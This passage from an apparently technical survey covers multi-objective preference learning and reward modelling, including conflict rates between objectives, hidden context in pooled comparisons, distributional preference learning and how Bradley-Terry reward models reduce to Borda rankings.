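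*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair of responses as conflicting when at least two objectives favour different responses. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 53.83% of pairs. In HelpSteer, the rate was 11.86% with three objectives, 15.89% with four and 17.94% with five.

In BeaverTails, the more helpful response is about as likely to be the safer one as not. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of strong conflict, but two unrelated labels would also disagree about half the time. The dataset's questions also concern unsafe topics, where a fuller answer can do more harm, so the labels probably disagree less often on everyday questions.

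Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared helpfulness with one other objective at a time. They used HelpSteer, where people scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the scores. For each objective, the response with the higher score counts as preferred, and Tsoi and Dönmez drop pairs with a tie on either objective. They then trained models at five or six different weightings of the two objectives and checked whether both improved:

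| Objective paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Weightings at which both improved |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Concision (HelpSteer) | 77.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | 0 of 5 |
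| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | 0 of 5 |

HelpSteer's raters scored verbosity, not concision. Tsoi and Dönmez reversed the verbosity labels to get the rate for concision, so 77.4% is 100% minus 22.6%. This means that the response with the higher helpfulness score was usually also the wordier one. It doesn't show that raters wanted short answers and had to give them up.

Dropping ties also raises the conflict rates, because a pair with equal scores on one objective can't be a conflict. Dropping them leaves 21,184 pairs for correctness but 11,256 for complexity, so the rates are based on different sets of pairs.

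The conflict rate also varies with length. When Tsoi and Dönmez kept only pairs that fit within 512 tokens, about a third of the data, the rate fell from 22.6% to 15.9% for verbosity and from 20.2% to 14.8% for complexity. Li and colleagues prepared their HelpSteer data with the same limit, which may be why their rate for all five objectives is lower than the rate Tsoi and Dönmez found for helpfulness and verbosity alone.

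### Conflicts that came from long, repetitive answers

On UltraFeedback, no model improved on both helpfulness and honesty, even though the two conflict in fewer than one pair in five. A second check that Tsoi and Dönmez ran before training also suggested that the objectives were compatible. Across the starting model's answers, scores for helpfulness and the other objective had correlations of 0.81 to 0.88.

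The trained models gave very long answers. Some averaged about 970 words, compared with 234 for the starting model, and nearly all their answers repeated the same phrases. Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a penalty on repetition, without retraining the models. On UltraFeedback, the answers became less than half as long, and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. On HelpSteer, the scores barely changed.

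The starting model's answers also changed under the penalty, so the fair comparison is with its new scores. Against that baseline, average scores improved on both objectives at every weighting for six of the eight pairings in the table, including verbosity and complexity. Only concision and truthfulness still involved a trade-off. Most of the apparent conflicts disappeared without any change to the preference data, though some of the gains in honesty were below 0.02 and each model comes from a single training run.

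Tsoi and Dönmez don't conclude that the objectives are compatible, because the penalty changed the wording and content of the answers as well as their length, and the same reward model scored both versions. That model may score repetition lower than people would. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that the labels contributed to the problem, since GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback correlate more strongly with length than the human scores in HelpSteer do.

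### What happens when nobody records the question

A developer can also lose the separate labels after collecting them. In about half of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. Developers who merge the halves to fit a single reward model usually leave out the label showing which question the rater was answering.

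Suppose a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign, and one response lists the tools while the other refuses. Raters pick the list when asked about helpfulness and the refusal when asked about harm. If the developer asks each question equally often, the choices split evenly and the best-fitting score gap is zero, as if the responses were equally good. If 60% of the questions are about helpfulness, the list scores 0.4 higher. The relative amount of data collected for each objective therefore sets the trade-off between them, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

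In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as which question the rater was asked. They prove that a reward model trained on merged comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, whatever the hidden context is.

The prompt gives a real reward model some clue about which objective applies. Obviously harmful requests come mostly from the harmlessness half of the data, so the model can learn to favour refusals for such requests. *Jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, often disguise the request, which weakens this clue.

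Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to known jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness half of the preference data scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, close to the midpoint of the other two rates.

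### Estimating a range of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. With means of 2 and 1, the chance is 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% if both are 2. The model can therefore explain a divided vote by a wide spread as well as by similar means. A second, *categorical* version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced utilities.

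To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response).

An r² near 1 means that the prompt and response explain almost all the variation in utility. The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

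Merging the data lowered r² in both versions, as expected if the missing question matters. But a single value is hard to interpret, because the mean-and-variance version gave 0.53 for the merged data and the categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone. A developer would need to compare the merged data with data for a single objective, which isn't possible if nobody recorded the objective.

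DPL can also make the reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. In the mean-and-variance version, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose the harmful response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful response ranks higher by mean, but the safe one ranks higher by 1st percentile, with −0.2 against −1.5.

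| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same with cautious scores | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same with cautious scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scores, since without them both versions of DPL did worse than standard training. Even the best result is well above the 3.7% from harmlessness data alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only which responses the reward models preferred and didn't use the models to train a chatbot.

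The formula also treats the utilities of the two responses as independent draws. In a real comparison, the same rater judges both by the same objective, so the utilities should be correlated. This makes it doubtful that the estimated range matches the real spread of opinion.

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024. HH-RLHF is still in use, but the methods from 2025 and 2026 described below keep the objectives separate from the start. DPL remains relevant where that isn't possible, for example when raters read the same instructions but apply different standards without saying so.

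### Separate rewards and chosen weights

When the objectives are known, a developer can keep them apart until the last step:

1. For each pair of responses, ask which is better on each objective, and store the answers separately.
2. Fit one reward model to the answers for each objective.
3. Choose weights that add up to 1, and use the weighted sum of the rewards as the overall score.
4. Train models for several sets of weights and compare how they do on each objective.

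The last step traces the *Pareto front*, the set of compromises where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Take a user who wants to get into a neighbour's locked shed, and three possible responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall score with weight w on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to pick the lock | 5 | 0 | 5w |
| Refuses | 0 | 5 | 5 − 5w |
| Suggests how to contact the owner | 3 | 4 | 4 − w |

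The third response wins when w is between 0.25 and 0.67. The refusal wins below that range, and the lock-picking instructions win above it. A developer who dislikes the result can change w without collecting new labels.

Weighted sums can miss some compromises. If the third response scored only 2 on each objective, neither of the others would beat it on both. But its overall score would always be 2, while one of the others would always score at least 2.5, so no choice of w would select it.

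Training a separate model for every weighting of the objectives takes a lot of compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes two approaches that take less. One trains a model for each objective and averages the models' parameters, or their predictions for the next word, in proportion to the weights. The other trains one model that is given the weights in its prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

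Tsoi and Dönmez tested averaging on helpfulness and harmlessness. They averaged the two trained models whose objective weights were closest to a target and compared the result with a model trained directly at that target. In the directly trained models, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the helpfulness score from −0.2 to 4.8 and the harm score from 2.5 to 12.0, so the two objectives trade off. The averaged models differed from the directly trained ones by about 1.1 points on helpfulness and 1.2 on harm. These differences are around a fifth and an eighth of those ranges, which is accurate enough to set the trade-off roughly but not precisely.

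A developer who trains a single model to handle different weights on the objectives has to choose which weights to train on. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but failed for humour and helpfulness, which needed more extreme weights. Their method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. They report the best Pareto front on most of their tasks with 8.95 GPU hours of training, about a tenth of what training a separate model for each set of weights required.

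### Should developers keep conflicting pairs?

Even with separate labels, training has to handle pairs whose two labels favour different responses. The simplest method adds the DPO losses for the two objectives, with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on the other objective. On a conflicting pair, this has the same effect as giving the more helpful response one of Liu and colleagues' partial labels, with a value of w. The score gap in favour of that response that minimises the loss is zero with equal weights and 0.85 with w = 0.7. These values are the same whether the response is slightly impolite or extremely dangerous.

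To test whether such pairs do harm, Li and colleagues built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicts. Scores on both objectives fell as the share of conflicts rose. With one of their two methods, the models trained on 90% conflicts were barely better than the starting model. Removing every conflict has a drawback, however, because the models trained on fewer conflicts covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

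SIPO tries to resolve conflicts between objectives by finding a response better than both originals. When response A is more helpful and response B is safer, the model generates, critiques and revises new responses. Models trained on the separate objectives then select a response C that they score above both A and B. Training on "C over A" and "C over B" involves no conflict. SIPO produced 2,102 such responses from 2,500 conflicting examples in BeaverTails.

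Li and colleagues report average gains of 2.1 points on helpfulness and 3.0 on harmlessness over other methods. But independent reward models scored the new BeaverTails responses, on average, as much safer than the originals and slightly less helpful than the more helpful original. On HelpSteer, where Li and colleagues used correctness and verbosity as the objectives, the new responses did score higher on both.

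Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, reached a different conclusion about conflicts while trying to reduce the number of labels needed. Labelling every pair on five objectives takes five times as many judgements as labelling it on one. Their method, OGC-DPO, treats each combination of pair and objective as a separate question and asks only the questions likely to change the model.

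The method multiplies two numbers for each question. The first is the difference between the model's current preference and a prediction of the label. If the model gives response x a 90% preference, and the predicted chance that x wins is 95% for helpfulness and 20% for harmlessness, the differences are 0.05 and 0.70, so by this measure the harmlessness question is the better one to ask. The second number measures how much the resulting update would differ from the updates that earlier labels for the same objective have provided.

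In each of six rounds, Vu and colleagues bought 300 labels for a pool of 3,000 pairs. Labelling the whole pool would have taken 6,000 labels with two objectives and 15,000 with five. These are the average rewards for their largest model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Dataset | Objectives | Random questions | Best earlier selection method | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | 9.37 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
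| UltraFeedback | 4 | 79.69 | 79.80 | 80.01 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 69.46 | 69.45 | 69.55 |

The gain is clear on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The other two gains are tiny, and the one on HelpSteer is smaller than the variation between evaluation runs. Reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles human labeling errors.

When Vu and colleagues then barred OGC-DPO from using conflicting pairs, average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A model's ranking of a conflicting pair can't match both objectives, so the model can learn from at least one of the labels. Conflicts made up 50% to 60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO chose on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. The HelpSteer share is far above the rates for the original dataset because the method selects for disagreement among newly generated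 responses.

Differences in data selection and training help reconcile the two findings. Li and colleagues raised the share of conflicts without choosing especially informative ones, and their training methods had no special way of handling opposing updates. Vu and colleagues chose pairs for their expected effect and used an update rule designed for conflicting objectives. Conflicting labels seem worth keeping if the training method can handle them, though neither experiment used new human judgements.

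### Changing the prompts instead

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute this ceiling to the prompts, because a plainly harmful request leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and helpful. When their starting model answered such requests, over 30% of its responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and generating 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 didn't help.

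Their method, MORA, has a language model combine a request of this kind with a different one, so that a good answer has to satisfy both objectives. A combined prompt might ask how to protect a house and how to disable a neighbour's alarm. MORA generates several versions of each prompt and several responses to each version. For each version, it pairs the most helpful safe response with the least helpful unsafe one, then keeps the version with the largest difference in helpfulness.

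Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these examples. When they trained on both objectives at once, the results were:

| Method | Harmless responses | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| DPO on the mixed data | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| MODPO | 69.42% | 75.03% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

Tsoi and Dönmez used MODPO, and MO-ODPO is one of the methods that put the weights in the prompt. MORA beats both on each measure, but the two columns come from different tests. The harmlessness test consists of harmful requests and the helpfulness test of ordinary ones, so a model can do well on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the ordinary ones. The results therefore show that MORA reduces unnecessary losses, such as ordinary answers that become worse after safety training, but not that it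 resolves cases where the two objectives conflict within a single request.

### The weights and the missing gaps

Someone still has to choose the weight for each objective. Putting the weights in the prompt lets each user decide, which is reasonable for humour or length. It is risky for harmlessness, because a user who wants dangerous instructions could set that weight to zero. Tsoi and Dönmez raise the same concern and suggest that the people affected should decide which trade-offs a system offers.

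A weight also has no fixed meaning until the rewards share a unit. In the shed example, doubling every helpfulness score doesn't change which response is more helpful, but it shifts the range of w in which the suggestion to contact the owner has the highest combined score from 0.25–0.67 to 0.14–0.5. Reward models fitted to comparisons have this problem. If raters agree more about harm than about helpfulness, equal weights will give harmlessness more influence. A developer can rescale the rewards to have the same spread, but that assumes a typical difference in harmlessness matters as much as a typical difference in helpfulness.

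Comparisons made separately for each objective lack preference strength, just as overall comparisons do, so Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem applies to each objective on its own. HelpSteer's scores from 0 to 4 retain some of this information, but Li and colleagues convert the scores into comparisons before training, as do Tsoi and Dönmez. A correct answer paired with a completely wrong one then counts the same as a pair that differs by one point.

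## How comparisons from different people are pooled

Raters can disagree because they want different things from a response. Most developers still fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons without recording who made each one, which is called *pooling*. The model gives each response a single score, so training has to turn conflicting choices into one ranking. In the simplest case, this ranking matches the result of a voting rule called the Borda count.

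### Why the reward model ranks responses by win rate

Take one prompt, and suppose that the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random from the same distribution. Write P(y over z) for the share of people who choose response y over response z. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry loss is

L(r) = −E[P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

averaged over the random pairs. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of how the best-fitting scores rank the responses:

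1. Raising the score r(y) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the average, over all opponents z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z).
2. At the minimum, this average is zero for every response. The win rate that the model predicts for y, averaged over opponents, therefore equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
3. All responses face the same mix of opponents. If y has a higher score than another response, the model predicts a higher win rate for y against every opponent, so y's Borda score must also be higher.

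Training matches each response's overall share of wins but can get individual pairs wrong. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that it also holds for DPO, where the probability of a response relative to the starting model replaces the score.

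The proof needs four conditions:

- There are enough comparisons for the recorded shares to match those in the population.
- The model can give each response any score, independently of the others.
- Every response faces the same mix of opponents. If some met only weak ones, the fitted scores would partly correct for that and no longer follow the raw win rates.
- The loss has a minimum at finite scores. A response that won every comparison would get an ever higher score, which Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent with a small penalty on large scores.

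They also checked the result on artificial data, with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued a response below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. Average utility therefore rises with the response's number across the whole range. But a response just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, while those above 0.8 win only about half. The learned scores closely followed the win rates, not average utility.

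### How an inferior response can change the winner

Suppose a user asks how to get a deposit back. Response a recommends negotiating with the landlord, b recommends going to court, and c is a clumsier version of b. Of the raters, 55% favour negotiating and rank the responses a, b, c. The other 45% favour court and rank them b, c, a. If the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the win rates are:

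| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| b | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| c | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model ranks b first, with scores of about 0.53 for b, 0 for a and −0.99 for c. It predicts that 63% of people prefer b to a, although 55% actually prefer a to b. If the developer had never generated c, a would have ranked first, preferred by 55% to 45%.

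Nobody prefers c to b, so c should have no bearing on whether to negotiate or go to court. Yet b overtakes a as soon as c makes up more than a tenth of the responses the developer draws for comparison. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many variants of the same answer. The number of variants of each answer in the dataset depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people want.

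There is a case for b as a compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas a comes last for 45%. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, which critics say can reward bland answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls such results counterintuitive and gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, but red wins seven comparisons to blue's six because all five prefer red to green.

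Raters could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who favour negotiating claimed to prefer c to b, b's Borda score would fall to 45%, and a would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting is well known for creating this kind of incentive.

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to see how often the choice of alternatives matters. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of options. Changing the mix altered the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the probability to other options was enough to change it.

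These figures show that the problem can arise without specially constructed preferences. They don't measure how often it occurs in chatbot training, because survey respondents describe themselves rather than compare two options. The estimated utilities also depend on an assumed choice formula.

### How pooling hides strong preferences

The other problem remains even when there are only two responses. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and all raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 10:

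| | Utility of x | Utility of y | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.3 | 95.3% |
| 40% of people | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03% |
| Whole population | 0.40 | 0.54 | 57.2% |

Response x wins 57.2% of the comparisons, but y has the higher average utility. The minority would lose 0.8 in utility if the model gave x, while the majority would lose only 0.3 if it gave y. Both groups choose almost without error, so a minority rater's choice has about the same effect as a majority rater's. A single person with the average utility gap (x minus y) of −0.14 would choose x only 20% of the time.

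If everyone in a population preferred x by about 0.029, each person would choose x 57.2% of the time, and the pooled comparisons would look exactly the same as those from the divided population. A developer should train the model to give y for the divided population and x for this one, but any algorithm that uses only pooled comparisons must treat them alike. Adding raters would make the estimate of 57.2% more precise but wouldn't show which population produced it.

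Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that average utility can't be identified from pooled comparisons when raters never make mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to any formula in which the chance of a choice changes smoothly with the utility gap. A developer who could infer one person's preference strength from Bradley-Terry noise therefore can't do the same once different people's comparisons are pooled. With three or more responses, the developer could check whether the log-odds add up, as Xing did. This could show that a single set of scores doesn't fit, but not which response has the highest average utility.

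Pooling sometimes gives the right order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. These conditions could roughly hold for small differences in wording, where raters' tastes vary without much pattern, but they fail when one group has much more at stake than the others.

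Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant reduces utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%, the average gain is 3.2 units, but the response that mentions the grant loses four out of five comparisons.

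Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda score is the average, across people, of the share of compared responses that each person likes less than it. Someone who thinks a response is by far the best can't raise its share above 100%, so extreme utilities count for less than they would in an average of utilities. The researchers point out that this can also be useful, because a model that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

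Shirali and colleagues defend average utility on the ground that people's choices don't determine the results of most alternative rules. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person can therefore give different results for the same choices. They prove that, among rules that combine people's utilities separately for each response, only weighted sums avoid this problem. The argument doesn't require equal weights, and they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

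### Linking choices to the same rater

A developer can recover some of the missing information by knowing which choices came from the same person. Without that knowledge, an even split between two responses could mean that everyone chose at random, that half the people firmly prefer each response, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, because they show only the overall balance of opinion.

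Asking the same rater twice helps show how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. In both the divided and the uniform population, two different people disagree about x and y 49% of the time. One person asked twice gives different answers about 5% of the time in the divided population and 49% in the uniform one. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates of disagreement measures lasting differences between people. To find out how many people have no preference, the developer also has to let them say so.

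Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat answers for only a small part of the dataset. Their tests use artificial data generated from the same assumptions as their theorems, so they don't establish how well this works with people. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the disagreement look more permanent than it is. The method also assumes that people without a preference split evenly when forced to choose, but undecided answers in the kidney survey weren't equivalent to random choices.

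Lasting disagreement still doesn't tell the developer whose preference is stronger. Shirali and colleagues try to estimate average utility from a dataset that links two comparisons by the same rater. They first train a network to predict how often one person's choices go together, which shows how widely utility gaps vary between people. They then add a correction for this variation to the DPO formula. With Δ as the gap on the logistic scale, the share of people choosing x is approximately

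σ(mean of Δ) + ½ · σ″(mean of Δ) · variance of Δ,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term.

In the divided population, solving the corrected formula gives an average gap of about −0.125, which is close to the true −0.14, but partly by luck. If the minority valued y at 0.5 instead of 0.9, x would be better on average by 0.02, but the formula would still give about −0.13. The minority picks y at least 98% of the time in both cases, so it is hard to tell a strong preference from a very strong one with only two choices per person.

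### How many repeats are enough?

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many times each person must judge the same pair before a developer can rank AI models by average utility. They assume that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same known β and that utilities lie between 0 and 1.

The obvious method estimates each person's gap from their win counts, limits the estimate to the possible range, and averages over people. Limiting the estimates biases them, because someone with a true gap of 1 can get an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high. Recruiting more people doesn't remove this bias. The number of repeats needed per person grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right.

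One of their better methods uses a different estimate. If a person chooses x in W out of d judgements, the estimated gap is

(1/β) · (H(W) − H(d − W)), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Four wins out of five with β = 10 give an estimate of 0.108. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, d, so the number needed grows only with log(1/Δ), and halving Δ adds a roughly constant number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than this logarithmic growth. A randomised version needs the same maximum number of repeats per person, but the average stays constant however small Δ is.

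The constants hidden in these results can be large. In the population where 40% strongly prefer y, the estimate favours x on average until each person has judged the pair about 50 times, again because large gaps produce almost no reversals when β = 10. With β = 1, y would win 53% of ordinary pooled comparisons, so the order would be right without repeats.

Existing datasets contain far fewer repeats. Aiyer and Shao mention that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread over different questions. A platform could ask some users to judge the same pair again, but few would do so 50 times.

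Repeated comparisons also don't make utilities comparable between people. Even with rater identities, a group that chooses more consistently appears to have larger utility gaps, so the developer has to assume something about each group's β before averaging.

### Asking every group about every pair

Shirali and colleagues also consider a developer who knows all the groups and gets a label from each of them for every pair. With two equally large groups whose gaps are Δ₁ and Δ₂ on the logistic scale, the chance that both choose x is σ(Δ₁)σ(Δ₂), and the chance that both choose y is σ(−Δ₁)σ(−Δ₂). The ratio of the first to the second is exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂). When the groups agree, the log-odds that they chose x are therefore Δ₁ + Δ₂, which is twice the average gap. The developer can reach the model with the best average utility by training DPO only on the pairs where the groups agree, with an adjustment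 for the number of groups.

The method discards most of the data when groups strongly disagree. For the 60–40 population, a developer would need three raters from the majority and two from the minority. All five would agree only about once in 9,400 rounds, and when they did, they would nearly always choose y, the right answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct loss function of this kind that reliably finds the best model must discard every pair on which raters disagree.

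The experiments used Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts and three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But labels for each pair were sampled until the three groups agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the labels discarded in the rejected rounds.

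A developer can use all the data by fitting a separate reward model to each group of raters and averaging the models' scores. The developer can then relabel the comparisons with the average and train on those labels as usual. This takes more computing power and storage, and it depends on sorting raters into the right groups. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a questionnaire could help with this, though it might not cover the differences that matter for a given prompt.

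### Unanimous preferences that the reward model reverses

When a reward model can give each response any score, it at least scores y above z if everyone prefers y to z. Voting theorists call this property *Pareto optimality*. It holds because y then wins at least as often as z against any other response, so y has the higher Borda score. But a reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it computes scores from features that many responses share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can make the model score z above y even when everyone prefers y.

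They assume that the raters' utilities and the reward model's scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Their proof uses six responses in three nearly identical pairs. In a concrete version, the features are detail and warmth, both measured relative to response c. Two thirds of raters give detail a weight of 0.2 and warmth a weight of 1. The others dislike detail (a weight of −1) and don't care about warmth (a weight of 0). Every rater ranks all six responses without error.

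| Response | Detail | Warmth | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1.40 | −2.00 | 0.93 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 1.38 | −1.90 | 0.89 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | −1.00 | 0.51 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 1.18 | −0.90 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because it is slightly warmer and the minority because it is slightly less detailed. The reward model uses one set of weights for all fifteen pairs. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.42 and warmth about 0.09, mainly because the majority prefers the more detailed response in all the other pairs. With those weights, the loss of detail in c′ outweighs its gain in warmth, so c scores higher.

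The same example violates *pairwise majority consistency*. Under this property, if a ranking matches the majority on every pair and the reward model can represent that ranking, the model must produce it. Here two thirds of raters agree on the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the model could reproduce it with weights of 0.2 and 1, but it puts c ahead of c′.

Such a reversal may do little harm. In this example, the two responses are almost identical, and the model predicts that 51% of people prefer c, although nobody does. The theorem shows that reversals can happen under the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of similar ones, but not how common or harmful they are. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to have a method that outperforms RLHF in practice.

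A loss that penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair, instead of with each rater, makes the model satisfy majority consistency. However, when scores are weighted sums, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority can still reverse a unanimous preference, because the direction doesn't distinguish a vote of 51% from one of 100%.

Their alternative fills a ranking from the top down. Each position goes to the response that wins the most head-to-head majority votes among those that some set of weights could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies both properties. It requires the majority's choice on every pair and a record of which choices are unanimous, but a typical dataset has one label per pair. They suggest estimating this information by sampling, or by predicting each rater's full ranking from a few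 choices.

A real reward model also learns its features during training rather than receiving a fixed list. More features would let it separate c′ from c, but they wouldn't make disagreement disappear, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). In the paper's example, two thirds of people prefer the first of three responses to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. As with a single rater's circular choices, no set of scores can fit all three pairs. Such circles stay hidden when a model has too few features to tell the responses apart, and adding features exposes them but doesn't let the model represent them.

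Dong and colleagues often found the best fit at an intermediate number of features in experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. They also cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can restore both properties that Ge and colleagues study.

### When each pair has only one label

A finding by Xiao and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict the Borda result. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of it, RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency if a single rater labels each comparison. Yet in the deposit example, the majority prefers a to both other responses, and the reward model ranks b first.

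The Borda example assumes that the developer knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair. If the data instead contain one label per pair, they record only a winner, so each pair counts as a complete victory and a response's Borda score depends on how many opponents it beat. If the recorded winners form a consistent order, such as a over b, a over c and b over c, then a has two wins, b one and c none. Ranking by wins reproduces that order, provided the model can give each response its own score.

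This makes the reward model consistent with the labels, but a label may not match the majority view in the population. If three randomly chosen raters each judge a different pair in the deposit example, all three labels match the majority only 30% of the time. In 45% of cases b wins both its comparisons, and in 25% each response wins once. Labels would match the majority more often if many raters voted on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model trained on such majority labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, known as the Copeland rule.

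A network can learn choice frequencies from similar prompts, so training on thousands of deposit questions with one label each is closer to the original Borda case. If the dataset also contains enough clumsy answers recommending court, their defeats will again raise the scores of the better-written answers recommending court above the score of the answer most people prefer.

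## How far pooled comparisons can miss average utility

Pooled comparisons can't always identify the response with the highest average utility, but a developer might accept one that comes close. Distortion measures how close a method is guaranteed to come. A method with a distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the highest average utility.

### Noiseless rankings

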